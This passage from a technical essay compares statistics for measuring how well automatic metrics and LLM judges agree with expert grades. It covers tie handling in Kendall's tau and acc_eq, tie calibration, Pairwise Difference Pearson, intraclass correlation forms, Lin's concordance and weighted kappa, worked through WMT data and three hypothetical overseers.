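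Tie rates varied much more among the metrics than among the experts. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, gave equal scores to 70% of the English-German pairs. Metric-X, a model trained to predict quality as a decimal number, did so for fewer than 1%. Like GEMBA, AI judges that answer in round numbers and people who mark on a short scale produce many ties.

WMT had dealt with ties in at least four ways since 2010. It used gamma in 2013, tau-b in 2021 and 2022, and for seven years a variant that counts each of the metric's ties as a discordant pair unless the experts have a tie there too. The choice had a large effect on the ranking of 18 metrics for English to German:

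| Metric | Tau-b | Ties count as discordant | acc<sub>eq</sub>, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 1st | 15th | 6th |
| MaTESe | 2nd | 16th | 4th |
| Metric-X | 4th | 1st | 1st |

MaTESe detects errors and adds them up, so it also produces many ties. Under the variant that penalizes ties, breaking them at random could have raised its result from −0.46 to about 0.15 without making its judgments any more accurate. Similarly, this variant gives overseer B 0.56 and C 0.70, but breaking B's ties at random would raise its expected result to 0.78.

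MaTESe's second place under tau-b had another cause. Like r, tau-b is undefined for a sentence if a metric gives all its translations the same score. The organisers left such sentences out of that metric's average, which created the loophole described earlier. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X had the higher average, 0.296 against 0.281.

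Replacing undefined values with 0 closes the loophole, but it unfairly gives no credit to a metric that correctly assigns equal scores to equally good translations. acc<sub>eq</sub> is always defined because its denominator is the number of all pairs.

However, an overseer can get a high acc<sub>eq</sub> without distinguishing between outputs. If it gives every output the same score, it is right about every pair that the experts tie. On the English-German data, a constant score got 0.534, while Metric-X, the best of the 18, reached 0.605. With the 100 proofs of which 90 deserve a 0 and 10 a 7, a constant score would get 0.82. That is almost exactly what C gets in the running example, where a constant score gets 0.04. So an acc<sub>eq</sub> means little without the share of pairs that the experts tie, just as an MAE means little without the MAE of a constant guess.

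### Tie calibration

An overseer who scores in decimals will almost never produce an exact tie, so acc<sub>eq</sub> will mark almost every pair that the experts tie as wrong. Suppose overseer A had scored the first two outputs 2.0 and 2.1. Hardly anyone would call this a worse judgement, but acc<sub>eq</sub> would drop from 1.00 to 0.96.

Deutsch and colleagues therefore added a procedure called tie calibration:

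1. List the differences between the overseer's scores over all pairs of outputs.
2. Take each of these differences in turn as a threshold ε, and treat all pairs whose scores differ by no more than ε as ties.
3. Calculate acc<sub>eq</sub> for each threshold and keep the highest value.

A threshold of 0.1 restores A's perfect result. No threshold above zero helps B or C. A threshold of one point would make C agree with the experts on the pair that only they tie, but it would also turn two pairs that C had ordered correctly into ties.

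The threshold can also help in interpreting the scores. For COMET-22, another trained metric, the best threshold on the English-German data was 0.11, so smaller differences were better treated as ties. But a threshold doesn't create a consistent ranking. With a threshold of 1 and scores of 1, 2 and 3, the middle output ties with both of the others, even though they don't tie with each other.

Choosing ε on the same data that we use to judge the overseer risks overfitting, since some of the gain from the best threshold may come from chance. Deutsch and colleagues tested how well a threshold chosen on one year's data works on another year's, using the trained metric BLEURT-20. For English to German, the borrowed threshold changed acc<sub>eq</sub> by about 2%, or roughly 0.01, which is larger than the gap between many neighbours in the ranking of 18 metrics. For Chinese to English, the threshold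 didn't carry over, probably because one year had 23% ties and the other 41%.

"Ties Matter" argues that fitting the tie threshold to the test data is fair because every metric gets the same advantage. This is reasonable for ranking metrics on a large data set, but less convincing for an oversight experiment with a few dozen outputs, or for a claim about how often an overseer will be right on new outputs. In those cases it would be safer to choose the threshold on one part of the data and calculate acc<sub>eq</sub> on the rest.

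Calibration can also turn a small difference into a tie, but it can't separate outputs to which an overseer gave the same score. If the experts also tie a share q of the pairs that the overseer ties, the overseer is right about that share. Breaking the ties at random would make it right about roughly (1 − q)/2 of them, which is more whenever q is below one third. B's q is one seventh, so breaking its ties at random would raise its expected acc<sub>eq</sub> to 0.857, above C's 0.821. An overseer can therefore still exploit acc<sub>eq</sub> by breaking ties at random, although acc<sub>eq</sub> is harder to exploit than the older variants.

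*How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) used the method outside translation, to compare GPT-4 and simpler metrics with human ratings of model answers on a short scale where ties were frequent. GPT-4 gave tied scores about as often as the human raters did, but BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts, produced far fewer ties.

### Objections to acc<sub>eq</sub>

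Rewarding an overseer for matching the experts' ties only makes sense if the tied items are equal in quality. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, accept that they are for detailed error counts by professional translators but doubt it for ratings from 1 to 5. Two essays rated 4 may differ a good deal in quality, but the rater can't record the difference on such a coarse scale. Proof grades are somewhere in between. Two proofs that tie at 0 or 7 are usually equally worthless or equally complete, while two proofs with 3 points may have little in common.

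Gao and colleagues compared Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and tau-b on 30 data sets with scores from 32 automatic metrics, but they didn't test acc<sub>eq</sub>. They measured how well each correlation separates one metric from another, using the average p-value over all pairs of metrics, where lower is better. Over all outputs together, the average was 0.107 for r, 0.118 for ρ and 0.125 for tau-b. Pearson's r also gave the most stable ranking of the metrics when the researchers split the data in half at random, although ρ was very close behind.

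Gao and colleagues also found that tau-b barely changes with how finely an overseer scores. When they averaged up to ten GPT-4 Turbo scores for the same text, the average could take many more values than a single score from 1 to 5. This raised r and ρ with the human ratings but left tau-b almost the same. They consider this a weakness of tau-b because they expect finer scores to carry more information. One could also see it as a strength if the aim is to compare judges with different scales without favouring the finer one.

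All statistics that count pairs also ignore how far apart the experts' grades for the two outputs are. An overseer is penalized as much for swapping two nearly equal outputs as for ranking a worthless output above a perfect one. Many small errors can therefore outweigh a few large ones.

### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, proposed Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) to bring back the size of the differences. It still compares outputs in pairs, and only pairs that answer the same task. But for each pair it takes the difference between the two overseer scores and the difference between the two expert grades, and then calculates Pearson's r over the differences from all tasks. With x<sub>ij</sub> for the overseer's score and y<sub>ij</sub> for the expert grade of system j on task i,

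PDP = Σ(x<sub>ij</sub> − x<sub>ik</sub>)(y<sub>ij</sub> − y<sub>ik</sub>) / √[ Σ(x<sub>ij</sub> − x<sub>ik</sub>)² · Σ(y<sub>ij</sub> − y<sub>ik</sub>)² ]

where the sums run over all tasks i and all pairs of systems j and k. Each pair enters in both directions, so the differences average zero and there is no mean to subtract.

If every task has the same number of outputs, we can get the same result more simply. We subtract the overseer's average for each task from its scores on that task, do the same with the expert grades, and calculate r on what remains. Being too generous on some tasks and too strict on others doesn't lower an overseer's r, provided that the differences within each task are right.

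With a single task, PDP is identical to r. If the eight outputs of the running example all answered one task, B would again score higher, with a PDP of 0.962 against 0.942 for C. C's reversals lower its PDP only slightly because they involve outputs one point apart. The reversed pair of outputs 4 and 5 contributes 1 × (−1) = −1 to the numerator, while the pair of outputs 1 and 8 contributes 7 × 6 = 42.

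Dilanni and Deutsch support PDP with several tests on WMT data. One uses a "sentinel", a metric that lacks information it needs to judge properly. This sentinel is given the translation but not the original text, so it can detect clumsy language but can't check whether the meaning is right. Of 26 metrics for English to German, acc<sub>eq</sub> ranked it 6th and PDP ranked it 16th.

Another test treated further rounds of human scoring as if they were metrics. If people still judge translation better than programs do, a good statistic should rank these rounds near the top. For English to German, PDP ranked two of them 1st and 2nd, while acc<sub>eq</sub> ranked them 5th and 8th.

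To find out what each statistic rewards, they also built artificial metrics that each count one type of error, using the experts' own annotations. The PDP of these metrics had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the average penalty for an error of that type, against 0.30 for acc<sub>eq</sub>. For the number of errors, the correlations were 0.40 for PDP and 0.66 for acc<sub>eq</sub>. For the total penalty, which is the number of errors times the average penalty, they were practically equal (0.88 and 0.90). PDP therefore favours overseers who catch the serious errors, and acc<sub>eq</sub> those who catch the frequent ones, but this test doesn't show that PDP is better overall.

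PDP also held up better than acc<sub>eq</sub> when the researchers added random noise to the scores, but worse when there was a single extreme outlier, as one would expect from a form of Pearson's r. PDP is undefined if an overseer gives equal scores to all outputs within every task, so Dilanni and Deutsch set it to 0 by convention in that case.

All this evidence comes from the people who proposed PDP, and Deutsch is also the first author of the paper that proposed acc<sub>eq</sub>. The data cover a few language pairs and no proofs or essays. The basic argument doesn't depend on translation, though. If a seven-point mistake is worse than a one-point mistake, a statistic that counts them the same omits important information.

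### What the translation tasks use

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) still used acc<sub>eq</sub> with tie calibration for single translations, comparing only translations of the same text. It used a different statistic for the average scores of whole systems.

General-purpose language models did poorly at scoring single translations. GPT-4.1 reached 0.489 and Claude 4 reached 0.352, while YiSi-1, a 2019 metric that compares a translation with a human one, came first with 0.558. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and suggest harder and longer texts, fewer texts per language and a wider range of languages as possible causes.

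Ties may be another reason a language model agrees less with human annotators on single translations. One of the baselines sees only the original text and gives all its translations the same score. Its result of 0.193 is therefore the share of pairs that the human annotators tied, which is far below the 53% in the older English-German data. Most annotators in 2025 used a slider from 0 to 100, which allows small differences. A language model that answers in round numbers would then tie many pairs that the annotators separated, and calibration can't separate them again. The results of UvA-MT fit this explanation. It scores a translation by the likelihood a language model assigns to it, which hardly ever produces ties, and it reached 0.464 on single translations. On system averages it came last, while Claude 4 was near the top.

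However, ties can't explain Llama 4 Maverick's 0.176. A large enough threshold would have turned all its pairs into ties and raised it to 0.193, the same as the baseline that never sees a translation. Missing scores or a calculation error seem more likely than poor judgement alone.

WMT (2026) plans to rank the entries by their correlation with human scores, both for single translations and for systems, but its task description, last updated on 29 July, does not yet specify which correlation statistic it will use. The annotators now see three translations side by side, so equal scores should more often be deliberate than when people rate translations one at a time. In its overview of this year's tasks, WMT (2026) also announces a new task of judging only whether a translation is free of errors. This task uses the Matthews correlation, which is Pearson's r for two yes-or-no variables.

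## Intraclass correlation and the choice among its forms

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates what share of the variation in a set of scores comes from real differences between the outputs. The rest comes from errors on single outputs and, in some forms of the ICC, from some raters being stricter than others. Unlike Pearson's r, every form falls when the overseer uses too little or too much of the scale. The ICC also measures errors relative to the spread of quality, which the MAE does not. Different forms can give very different values for the same overseer. Overseer A gets 1.00 on one form and 0.79 on another.

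### Splitting the variation

Suppose k raters score the same n outputs. In the running example n is 8 and k is 2, because the raters are one overseer and the expert. The usual model treats z<sub>ij</sub>, the score that rater j gives to output i, as a sum of four terms:

z<sub>ij</sub> = μ + o<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here μ is the overall average, o<sub>i</sub> is how far the quality of output i is above or below that average, c<sub>j</sub> is how generous rater j is, and e<sub>ij</sub> is the remaining error. The last three terms have variances σ<sub>o</sub>², σ<sub>c</sub>² and σ<sub>e</sub>². A two-way analysis of variance estimates these variances from three mean squares. In the table, m<sub>i</sub> is the average score of output i, g<sub>j</sub> is the average score that rater j gives, and m is the average of all scores.

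| Mean square | Formula | Estimates | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, MS<sub>O</sub> | k Σ(m<sub>i</sub> − m)² / (n − 1) | kσ<sub>o</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>² | 6.57 |
| Raters, MS<sub>R</sub> | n Σ(g<sub>j</sub> − m)² / (k − 1) | nσ<sub>c</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>² | 4.00 |
| Residual, MS<sub>E</sub> | ΣΣ(z<sub>ij</sub> − m<sub>i</sub> − g<sub>j</sub> + m)² / [(n − 1)(k − 1)] | σ<sub>e</sub>² | 1.71 |

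The expert's average score is 3 and overseer B's is 4, so each is half a point from the overall average of 3.5. This gives MS<sub>R</sub> = 8 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 4. The averages of the eight outputs run from 1.5 to 6, and their squared deviations from 3.5 add up to 23, so MS<sub>O</sub> = 2 × 23/7 = 6.57.

We can now solve for the variances:

- σ<sub>o</sub>² = (MS<sub>O</sub> − MS<sub>E</sub>)/k = (6.57 − 1.71)/2 = 2.43
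- σ<sub>c</sub>² = (MS<sub>R</sub> − MS<sub>E</sub>)/n = (4.00 − 1.71)/8 = 0.29
- σ<sub>e</sub>² = MS<sub>E</sub> = 1.71

The consistency form of the ICC is σ<sub>o</sub>²/(σ<sub>o</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²), which is 2.43/4.14 = 0.586 for B. The absolute agreement form also counts differences in generosity as unwanted variation, so it is σ<sub>o</sub>²/(σ<sub>o</sub>² + σ<sub>c</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²), or 2.43/4.43 = 0.548. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that consistency is enough when a constant bias does no harm and only the order of the items and the differences between them matter.

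### Four formulas and two sets of names

Both forms have versions for a single rater and for the average of k raters. Two naming systems are in use, those of Shrout and Fleiss (1979) and McGraw and Wong (1996).

| Form | McGraw–Wong | Shrout–Fleiss | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, single rater | ICC(C,1) | ICC(3,1) | (MS<sub>O</sub> − MS<sub>E</sub>) / [MS<sub>O</sub> + (k − 1)MS<sub>E</sub>] | 1.00 | 0.586 | 0.942 |
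| Absolute agreement, single rater | ICC(A,1) | ICC(2,1) | (MS<sub>O</sub> − MS<sub>E</sub>) / [MS<sub>O</sub> + (k − 1)MS<sub>E</sub> + (k/n)(MS<sub>R</sub> − MS<sub>E</sub>)] | 0.788 | 0.548 | 0.949 |
| Consistency, average of k | ICC(C,k) | ICC(3,k) | (MS<sub>O</sub> − MS<sub>E</sub>) / MS<sub>O</sub> | 1.00 | 0.739 | 0.970 |
| Absolute agreement, average of k | ICC(A,k) | ICC(2,k) | (MS<sub>O</sub> − MS<sub>E</sub>) / [MS<sub>O</sub> + (MS<sub>R</sub> − MS<sub>E</sub>)/n] | 0.881 | 0.708 | 0.974 |

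The McGraw–Wong names are easier to read, since C stands for consistency and A for absolute agreement, and *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* recommends them for that reason. In the Shrout–Fleiss system, a 2 means that the raters are a random sample from a larger group, and a 3 means that they are the only raters of interest. The choice between fixed and random raters is independent of the choice between consistency and absolute agreement, although the Shrout–Fleiss system can suggest that fixed raters call for consistency and random raters for absolute agreement. McGraw and Wong defined ten forms, and *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* shows that four of them, including absolute agreement between fixed raters, have no Shrout–Fleiss name. Liljequist and colleagues show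 that the formulas are the same whether the raters are fixed or random, so a researcher only has to decide whether the offset matters and whether the scores in use come from one rater or from an average.

Liljequist and colleagues advise calculating both single-rater forms and comparing them. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, as it is for overseer A, some raters are more generous than others. For overseer C the two are nearly equal. Its absolute agreement is slightly higher because the estimate of σ<sub>c</sub>², the extra variance in that form's denominator, is slightly negative (−0.05). The estimate is negative because C's average equals the expert's exactly, which is closer than one would expect given the errors on eight outputs.

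The ratio MS<sub>R</sub>/MS<sub>E</sub> tests such a bias for significance. For B it is 2.33, below the 5.59 needed for significance at the 5% level with only eight outputs. B's scores are a full point too high on average, but a sample this small can't rule out chance.

Shrout and Fleiss also defined a one-way form, ICC(1,1), which assumes that raters don't differ in generosity. It gives 0.949 for C, close to the other two single-rater values. For A it gives 0.763, which estimates neither consistency nor absolute agreement, and Liljequist and colleagues advise against using it when there is bias.

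### Why overseer B falls so far

B has a higher Pearson correlation than C (0.962 against 0.942), but its consistency is only 0.586. Its offset can't be the reason, since consistency ignores offsets. The cause is its narrow range of scores. With two raters, the formula for consistency simplifies to

ICC(C,1) = r × 2s<sub>x</sub>s<sub>y</sub> / (s<sub>x</sub>² + s<sub>y</sub>²)

where s<sub>x</sub> and s<sub>y</sub> are again the standard deviations of the overseer's scores and the expert grades. The fraction is 1 if the two spreads are equal and falls as they move apart. B's scores have about a third of the spread of the expert grades, which makes the fraction 0.609, and 0.962 × 0.609 = 0.586. C's scores have exactly the same spread as the expert grades, so its consistency equals its r.

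The model behind the ICC allows raters to differ by a constant and by random errors, but it has no term for a rater who compresses the scale. B scores the worst outputs three points too high and the best one two points too low, and the analysis of variance counts this regular pattern as residual error.

"Consistency" is therefore a slightly misleading name. An overseer can put every output in the right order, with proportional gaps, and still have low consistency. The overseer from the section on Pearson's r who gave each output a tenth of its expert grade would have a consistency of 0.20. If we can rescale the scores before using them, the low value signals a problem that rescaling will fix. But if someone compares B's scores with a fixed pass mark of 6, B will fail every output, including the two that deserve to pass.

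### Lin's concordance coefficient

The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed a closely related measure in 1989. His concordance coefficient asks how close the pairs of scores lie to the line on which overseer and expert are equal, whereas r accepts any rising line:

ρ<sub>c</sub> = 2r s<sub>x</sub>s<sub>y</sub> / (s<sub>x</sub>² + s<sub>y</sub>² + offset²)

This coefficient equals r times a penalty factor, 2s<sub>x</sub>s<sub>y</sub>/(s<sub>x</sub>² + s<sub>y</sub>² + offset²), which is 1 only if the overseer's scores have the same average and spread as the experts' grades.

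| Overseer | r | Penalty factor | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| B | 0.962 | 0.535 | 0.515 |
| C | 0.942 | 1.00 | 0.942 |

The split is useful because the two factors need different remedies. A low penalty factor means the overseer's scores need recalibrating, while a low r means the overseer can't tell the outputs apart well enough. For B, nearly all of the loss comes from the penalty factor.

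With two raters, the concordance coefficient and ICC(A,1) differ only in how they correct for small samples. For A, the values are 0.765 and 0.788 with eight outputs, and they would be almost identical with several hundred. The concordance coefficient also equals quadratically weighted kappa, a statistic for grades in ordered categories.

Concordance is also a rescaled squared error:

ρ<sub>c</sub> = 1 − RMSE² / (s<sub>x</sub>² + s<sub>y</sub>² + offset²)

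The denominator is the average squared difference between the overseer's scores and the expert grades when each score is paired with the grade of a randomly chosen output. A and B both have an RMSE of 2.00, but the denominator is 17 for A and 8.25 for B. B's scores are always near the middle of the scale, so they would differ less from randomly paired grades than A's would, and the same error therefore lowers B's coefficient more.

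### Averaging the overseer with the expert

The averaged forms, ICC(C,k) and ICC(A,k), are always higher than the single-rater forms if the latter are between 0 and 1. The average of several raters is more reliable than one rater because random errors partly cancel. The single-rater value determines the averaged one through the Spearman–Brown formula:

averaged ICC = k × single ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × single ICC]

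If a single rater's consistency is 0.60, the consistency of the average of two raters is 1.20/1.60 = 0.75. Weak overseers gain most in relative terms, since 0.20 rises to 0.33 while 0.90 rises only to 0.95. In the running example, B rises from 0.586 to 0.739.

The ICC of 0.75 correctly estimates the reliability of the mean of the overseer's score and the expert's grade, but that reliability is rarely of interest. When the overseer works alone, there is no expert grade to average with, so the single-rater value of 0.60 is the relevant one.

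*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses the averaged form in this situation, to test with fewer human annotations whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator. The method draws 20 random subsets of the items and calculates how well the judge agrees with other AI models on each. People then annotate only the subset on which this agreement is closest to its value for the full data set. In tests with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings of summaries, stories and medical texts, the method reduced the error in the estimated ICC by 26.7% compared with picking items at random.

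The paper uses ICC(3,k), with the judge and the human score as the two raters, because the same raters assess all the outputs and because it reports the reliability of an average rating. The first reason doesn't determine the choice, since the single-rater and absolute agreement forms also work with a fixed set of raters. The second conflicts with the paper's aim of replacing the annotator with the judge. The judge's scores will then be used alone, so ICC(C,1) would fit better, or ICC(A,1) if the level of the scores matters. The human score is often an average over several people, which is fine because it serves as the reference. The problem is that ICC(3,k) measures the reliability of the average of that score and the judge's.

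The choice has practical consequences because Unell and colleagues also test whether a judge passes a threshold for deployment:

| Threshold for ICC(3,k) | Equivalent for the judge alone, ICC(3,1) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |

Overseer B would pass the first two thresholds. Overseer A would pass all three with a perfect ICC, even if it added five points to every grade instead of two. The researchers apply the same thresholds to Spearman's ρ and Kendall's tau, which don't include this averaging, so an ICC of 0.7 is easier to reach than the shared thresholds imply.

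Their comparison of sampling methods probably doesn't suffer much. The averaged ICC rises whenever the single-rater ICC does, so the two rank judges identically, and every threshold for one has an equivalent for the other. The method's advantage in a single use is modest in any case. It came closer to the true ICC than random selection did in 55% of individual trials, and for pass-or-fail decisions based on the ICC its win rate was 0.508, where 0.5 would mean no advantage. (The paper's table of formulas also gives the one-way forms the residual mean square. They need the variation within outputs, which includes differences in generosity. This doesn't affect the results, which use only ICC(3,k).)

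### The overseer as one more expert

A more basic objection to all forms of the ICC is that they treat the overseer and the expert as interchangeable. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* describes the two-rater model behind ICC(2,1) as assuming that both raters are drawn at random from a larger population and that their errors have the same variance. In an oversight experiment, the expert grade is the reference against which the overseer is evaluated. The two raters are not drawn from the same population, and there is usually no reason to expect their errors to be equally large.

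This can give the less accurate of two overseers the higher ICC. Suppose an overseer's scores have no offset and a correlation of 0.6 with the expert grades. Its RMSE is lowest when its scores have 0.6 times the spread of the expert grades, because an overseer that is unsure about an output should score it close to the average. The table compares these cautious scores with the same scores stretched to the experts' full spread.

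| Scores | r | RMSE, in standard deviations of the expert grades | ICC(C,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Stretched | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Stretching the overseer's scores to match the spread of the expert grades raises the ICC, even though it makes the errors about 12% larger. Matching the spreads would be reasonable if the expert were just another rater. But when the overseer's task is to predict the expert grade, it can get a higher ICC by giving scores that are more extreme than its evidence supports.

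The same assumptions are reasonable when we measure experts against each other. No expert is the reference for the others, any of them could have graded the outputs, and a difference in generosity between them is a source of error. ICC(A,1) then estimates how reliable one expert's grade is. The averaged form, ICC(A,k), is also appropriate here, because researchers often use the average of several experts' grades as their reference. It estimates how reliable that average is, and that reliability limits the agreement an overseer can reach.

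*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* uses the ICC this way to measure agreement among doctors, whose treatment decisions it compares with and without AI assistance. It treats both the doctors and the patients as random samples from larger groups and calculates all four forms in the table above.

The ICC is also defensible if the aim is to find out whether an overseer could serve as one of the experts on a panel. In that case we are testing interchangeability rather than assuming it. A single ICC between the overseer and one expert can't test this. We would need at least two experts, to see whether the overseer agrees with each of them about as well as they agree with each other.

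### Panels of people, panels of models and three grading scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the ICC both within and between groups of raters. They took 25 items from each of six public test sets, covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and general questions. Twelve graduate students and six AI judges scored all 150 items on three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed in range but not in precision. The students waited about a week or more before scoring the same test set on a different scale, to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores.

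| Statistic | Scale 0–5 | Scale 0–10 | Scale 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC among 12 people | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| ICC among 6 AI judges | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| ICC between people and judges | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| MAE as a share of the scale | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.115 |

The first two rows describe panel averages, and the people's panel was twice as large as the AI judges' panel. Because of this, the people's average is slightly more reliable on the 0-to-5 scale, even though a single person is less reliable than a single AI judge (about 0.65 versus 0.74, from running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards).

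For summaries, the conversion makes the AI judges look much worse. Li and colleagues report 0.930 for the people and 0.573 for the judges. The equivalent values for single raters are 0.53 and 0.18, so one AI judge's score for a summary was a very poor predictor of another's.

The single-rater formula, ICC(A,1), can also be applied to averaged scores. The comparison between people and judges does this, treating each panel's average as one rater. The value of 0.853 therefore measures agreement between the human panel's average and the average of six models. Individually, the judges ranged from 0.816 for GPT-4o to 0.596 for Mistral-7B, a small open model, and these are the relevant values for anyone planning to use one judge.

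Pooling the six test sets also hides large differences in agreement. On the 0-to-5 scale, the ICC between people and judges was 0.905 for sentence similarity, 0.891 for moral choices and 0.862 for toxicity, but between 0.52 and 0.58 for summaries, truthfulness and general questions. The pooled ICC of 0.853 is so much higher than these last three probably because some test sets get higher scores than others, and the ICC counts this as real variation between items. A judge can reproduce those differences just by recognising the kind of item.

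The general questions had the lowest ICC of the six (0.517) and the lowest MAE (0.085 of the scale). This is probably restriction of range again, with most of the answers about equally good. Sentence similarity had a larger MAE (0.102) but the highest ICC, presumably because the sentence pairs ranged from unrelated to nearly identical. Li and colleagues recommend reporting both statistics.

The researchers' main conclusion is that AI judges agree best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. The ICCs for the 0-to-5 and 0-to-100 scales differ by 0.013, which is less than the standard error of roughly 0.02 for an ICC of 0.85 over 150 items. When the researchers reran two of the judges at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, Gemini's ICC on the 0-to-100 scale varied between 0.704 and 0.784, far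 more than the difference between the two scales.

The 0-to-10 scale did poorly more consistently, coming last for five of the six judges. But it is hard to see why it should do worse than both a shorter and a longer scale, especially when raters can use fractions, and it was the best of the three for the general questions.

Comparing each judge with itself shows more clearly that the scale can matter. If a judge only converted the same opinion to different ranges, its scores would agree almost perfectly after rescaling. For Mistral-7B, the absolute agreement across the three scales was 0.94 on sentence similarity but only 0.48 on the general questions. Some of that disagreement would probably have appeared even if the judge had scored the same answers three times on one scale.

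## Weighted kappa and the correction for chance

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often an overseer gives the expert's exact grade than it would by chance. Weighted kappa also gives credit for near misses, so a score one point off counts for more than a score seven points off. With quadratic weights, the most common choice, overseers A, B and C get 0.765, 0.515 and 0.942. These are also their concordance coefficients, since the two statistics are the same on numeric grades.

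### The table of joint grades

Kappa is computed from a table that counts how often each expert grade occurs with each overseer score. For the running example, the full table would have 11 rows and 11 columns. The smaller table below groups the grades as low (0 to 2), middle (3 to 5) and high (6 to 10).

| | C low | C middle | C high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert low | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Expert middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
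| Expert high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The exact matches lie on the diagonal. There are four, so the observed agreement p<sub>o</sub> is 4/8 = 0.5. The totals are called margins, and they determine the agreement expected by chance: p<sub>e</sub> = (4 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2)/64 = 0.375. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the overseer achieves:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>) = 0.125/0.625 = 0.20

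Jacob Cohen introduced this statistic in 1960 and added weights in 1968. Let p<sub>gh</sub> be the share of outputs with expert grade g and overseer score h, and let p<sub>g</sub> and q<sub>h</sub> be the margins as shares. Weighted kappa is then

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − Σ w<sub>gh</sub> p<sub>gh</sub> / Σ w<sub>gh</sub> p<sub>g</sub> q<sub>h</sub>

where the weight w<sub>gh</sub> is the penalty for scoring h when the expert gave g. Linear weights are |g − h| and quadratic weights are (g − h)². If every mismatch has a weight of 1, the formula reduces to plain kappa. Many papers divide the weights by their largest value, which changes nothing because the factor cancels.

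In the small table, linear kappa is 0.43 and quadratic kappa is 0.64. All four mismatches are between neighbouring categories, so the observed disagreement is 0.5 with any of the three weightings. Only the disagreement expected by chance changes, from 0.625 for unweighted kappa to 0.875 with linear weights and 1.375 with quadratic weights.

### What "chance" means

Suppose we shuffle the overseer's scores at random among the outputs and calculate the disagreement with the expert. The average over all possible shuffles is the chance disagreement in kappa's denominator. We can calculate this average from the margins alone, because shuffling doesn't change how often the overseer or the expert uses each score. Kappa therefore compares the overseer with one who uses each score just as often but ignores the outputs, rather than with one who picks scores evenly from the scale.

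This has the advantage that an overseer who gives every output the same score always gets a kappa of 0, since shuffling identical scores has no effect. MAE and acc<sub>eq</sub> need a separate baseline to expose such an overseer. The disadvantage is that each overseer has a different baseline, as the full 11-grade scale shows:

| Overseer | Kappa | Mean absolute error, observed / shuffled | Linear kappa | Mean squared error, observed / shuffled | Quadratic kappa |
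|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.085 | 2.00 / 3.375 | 0.407 | 4.00 / 17.00 | 0.765 |
| B | 0.034 | 1.75 / 2.50 | 0.300 | 4.00 / 8.25 | 0.515 |
| C | 0.111 | 0.75 / 2.875 | 0.739 | 0.75 / 13.00 | 0.942 |

Plain kappa is of little use here because exact matches are rare. C has two, B has one and A has none. Both weighted versions rank C first, A second and B last. With quadratic weights, C is 0.18 ahead of A and A is 0.25 ahead of B, while with linear weights those gaps are 0.33 and 0.11.

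Linear kappa is also a weighted average of the plain kappas at every possible pass mark, as Warrens (2012) explains in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*. The difference between two grades is the number of pass marks that separate them. For overseer C, the plain kappas are 1.00 at pass marks of 2, 4, 5 and 7, 0.50 at 3, and 0.33 at 1 and 6. Their weighted average is 0.739.

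### Why quadratic kappa equals Lin's coefficient

Joint tables make quadratic kappa look more complicated than it is. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, derive it directly from the two lists of scores. In the notation used here:

1. Each output contributes its squared error to the observed disagreement, so Σ(g − h)² p<sub>gh</sub> is the mean squared error, RMSE².
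2. Under shuffling, overseer scores and expert grades are unrelated. The expected squared difference between two unrelated quantities is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their averages, s<sub>x</sub>² + s<sub>y</sub>² + offset².
3. Therefore κ<sub>q</sub> = 1 − RMSE² / (s<sub>x</sub>² + s<sub>y</sub>² + offset²), which is Lin's concordance coefficient.

The identity is exact if the variances use a divisor of n, as they do throughout the running example. With the more common divisor of n − 1, the offset term must be multiplied by n/(n − 1), as in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021).

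Fleiss and Cohen linked quadratic kappa to the intraclass correlation in 1973. The relevant form is ICC(A,1), which is almost identical to Lin's coefficient in large samples. Quadratic kappa treats the categories as equally spaced numbers, so calling kappa a measure for categories and the ICC a measure for numbers is misleading. If the six grades on the unevenly spaced *QEDBENCH* scale were numbered from 1 to 6, the step from 0.9 to 1 would count as much as the step from 0 to 0.25.

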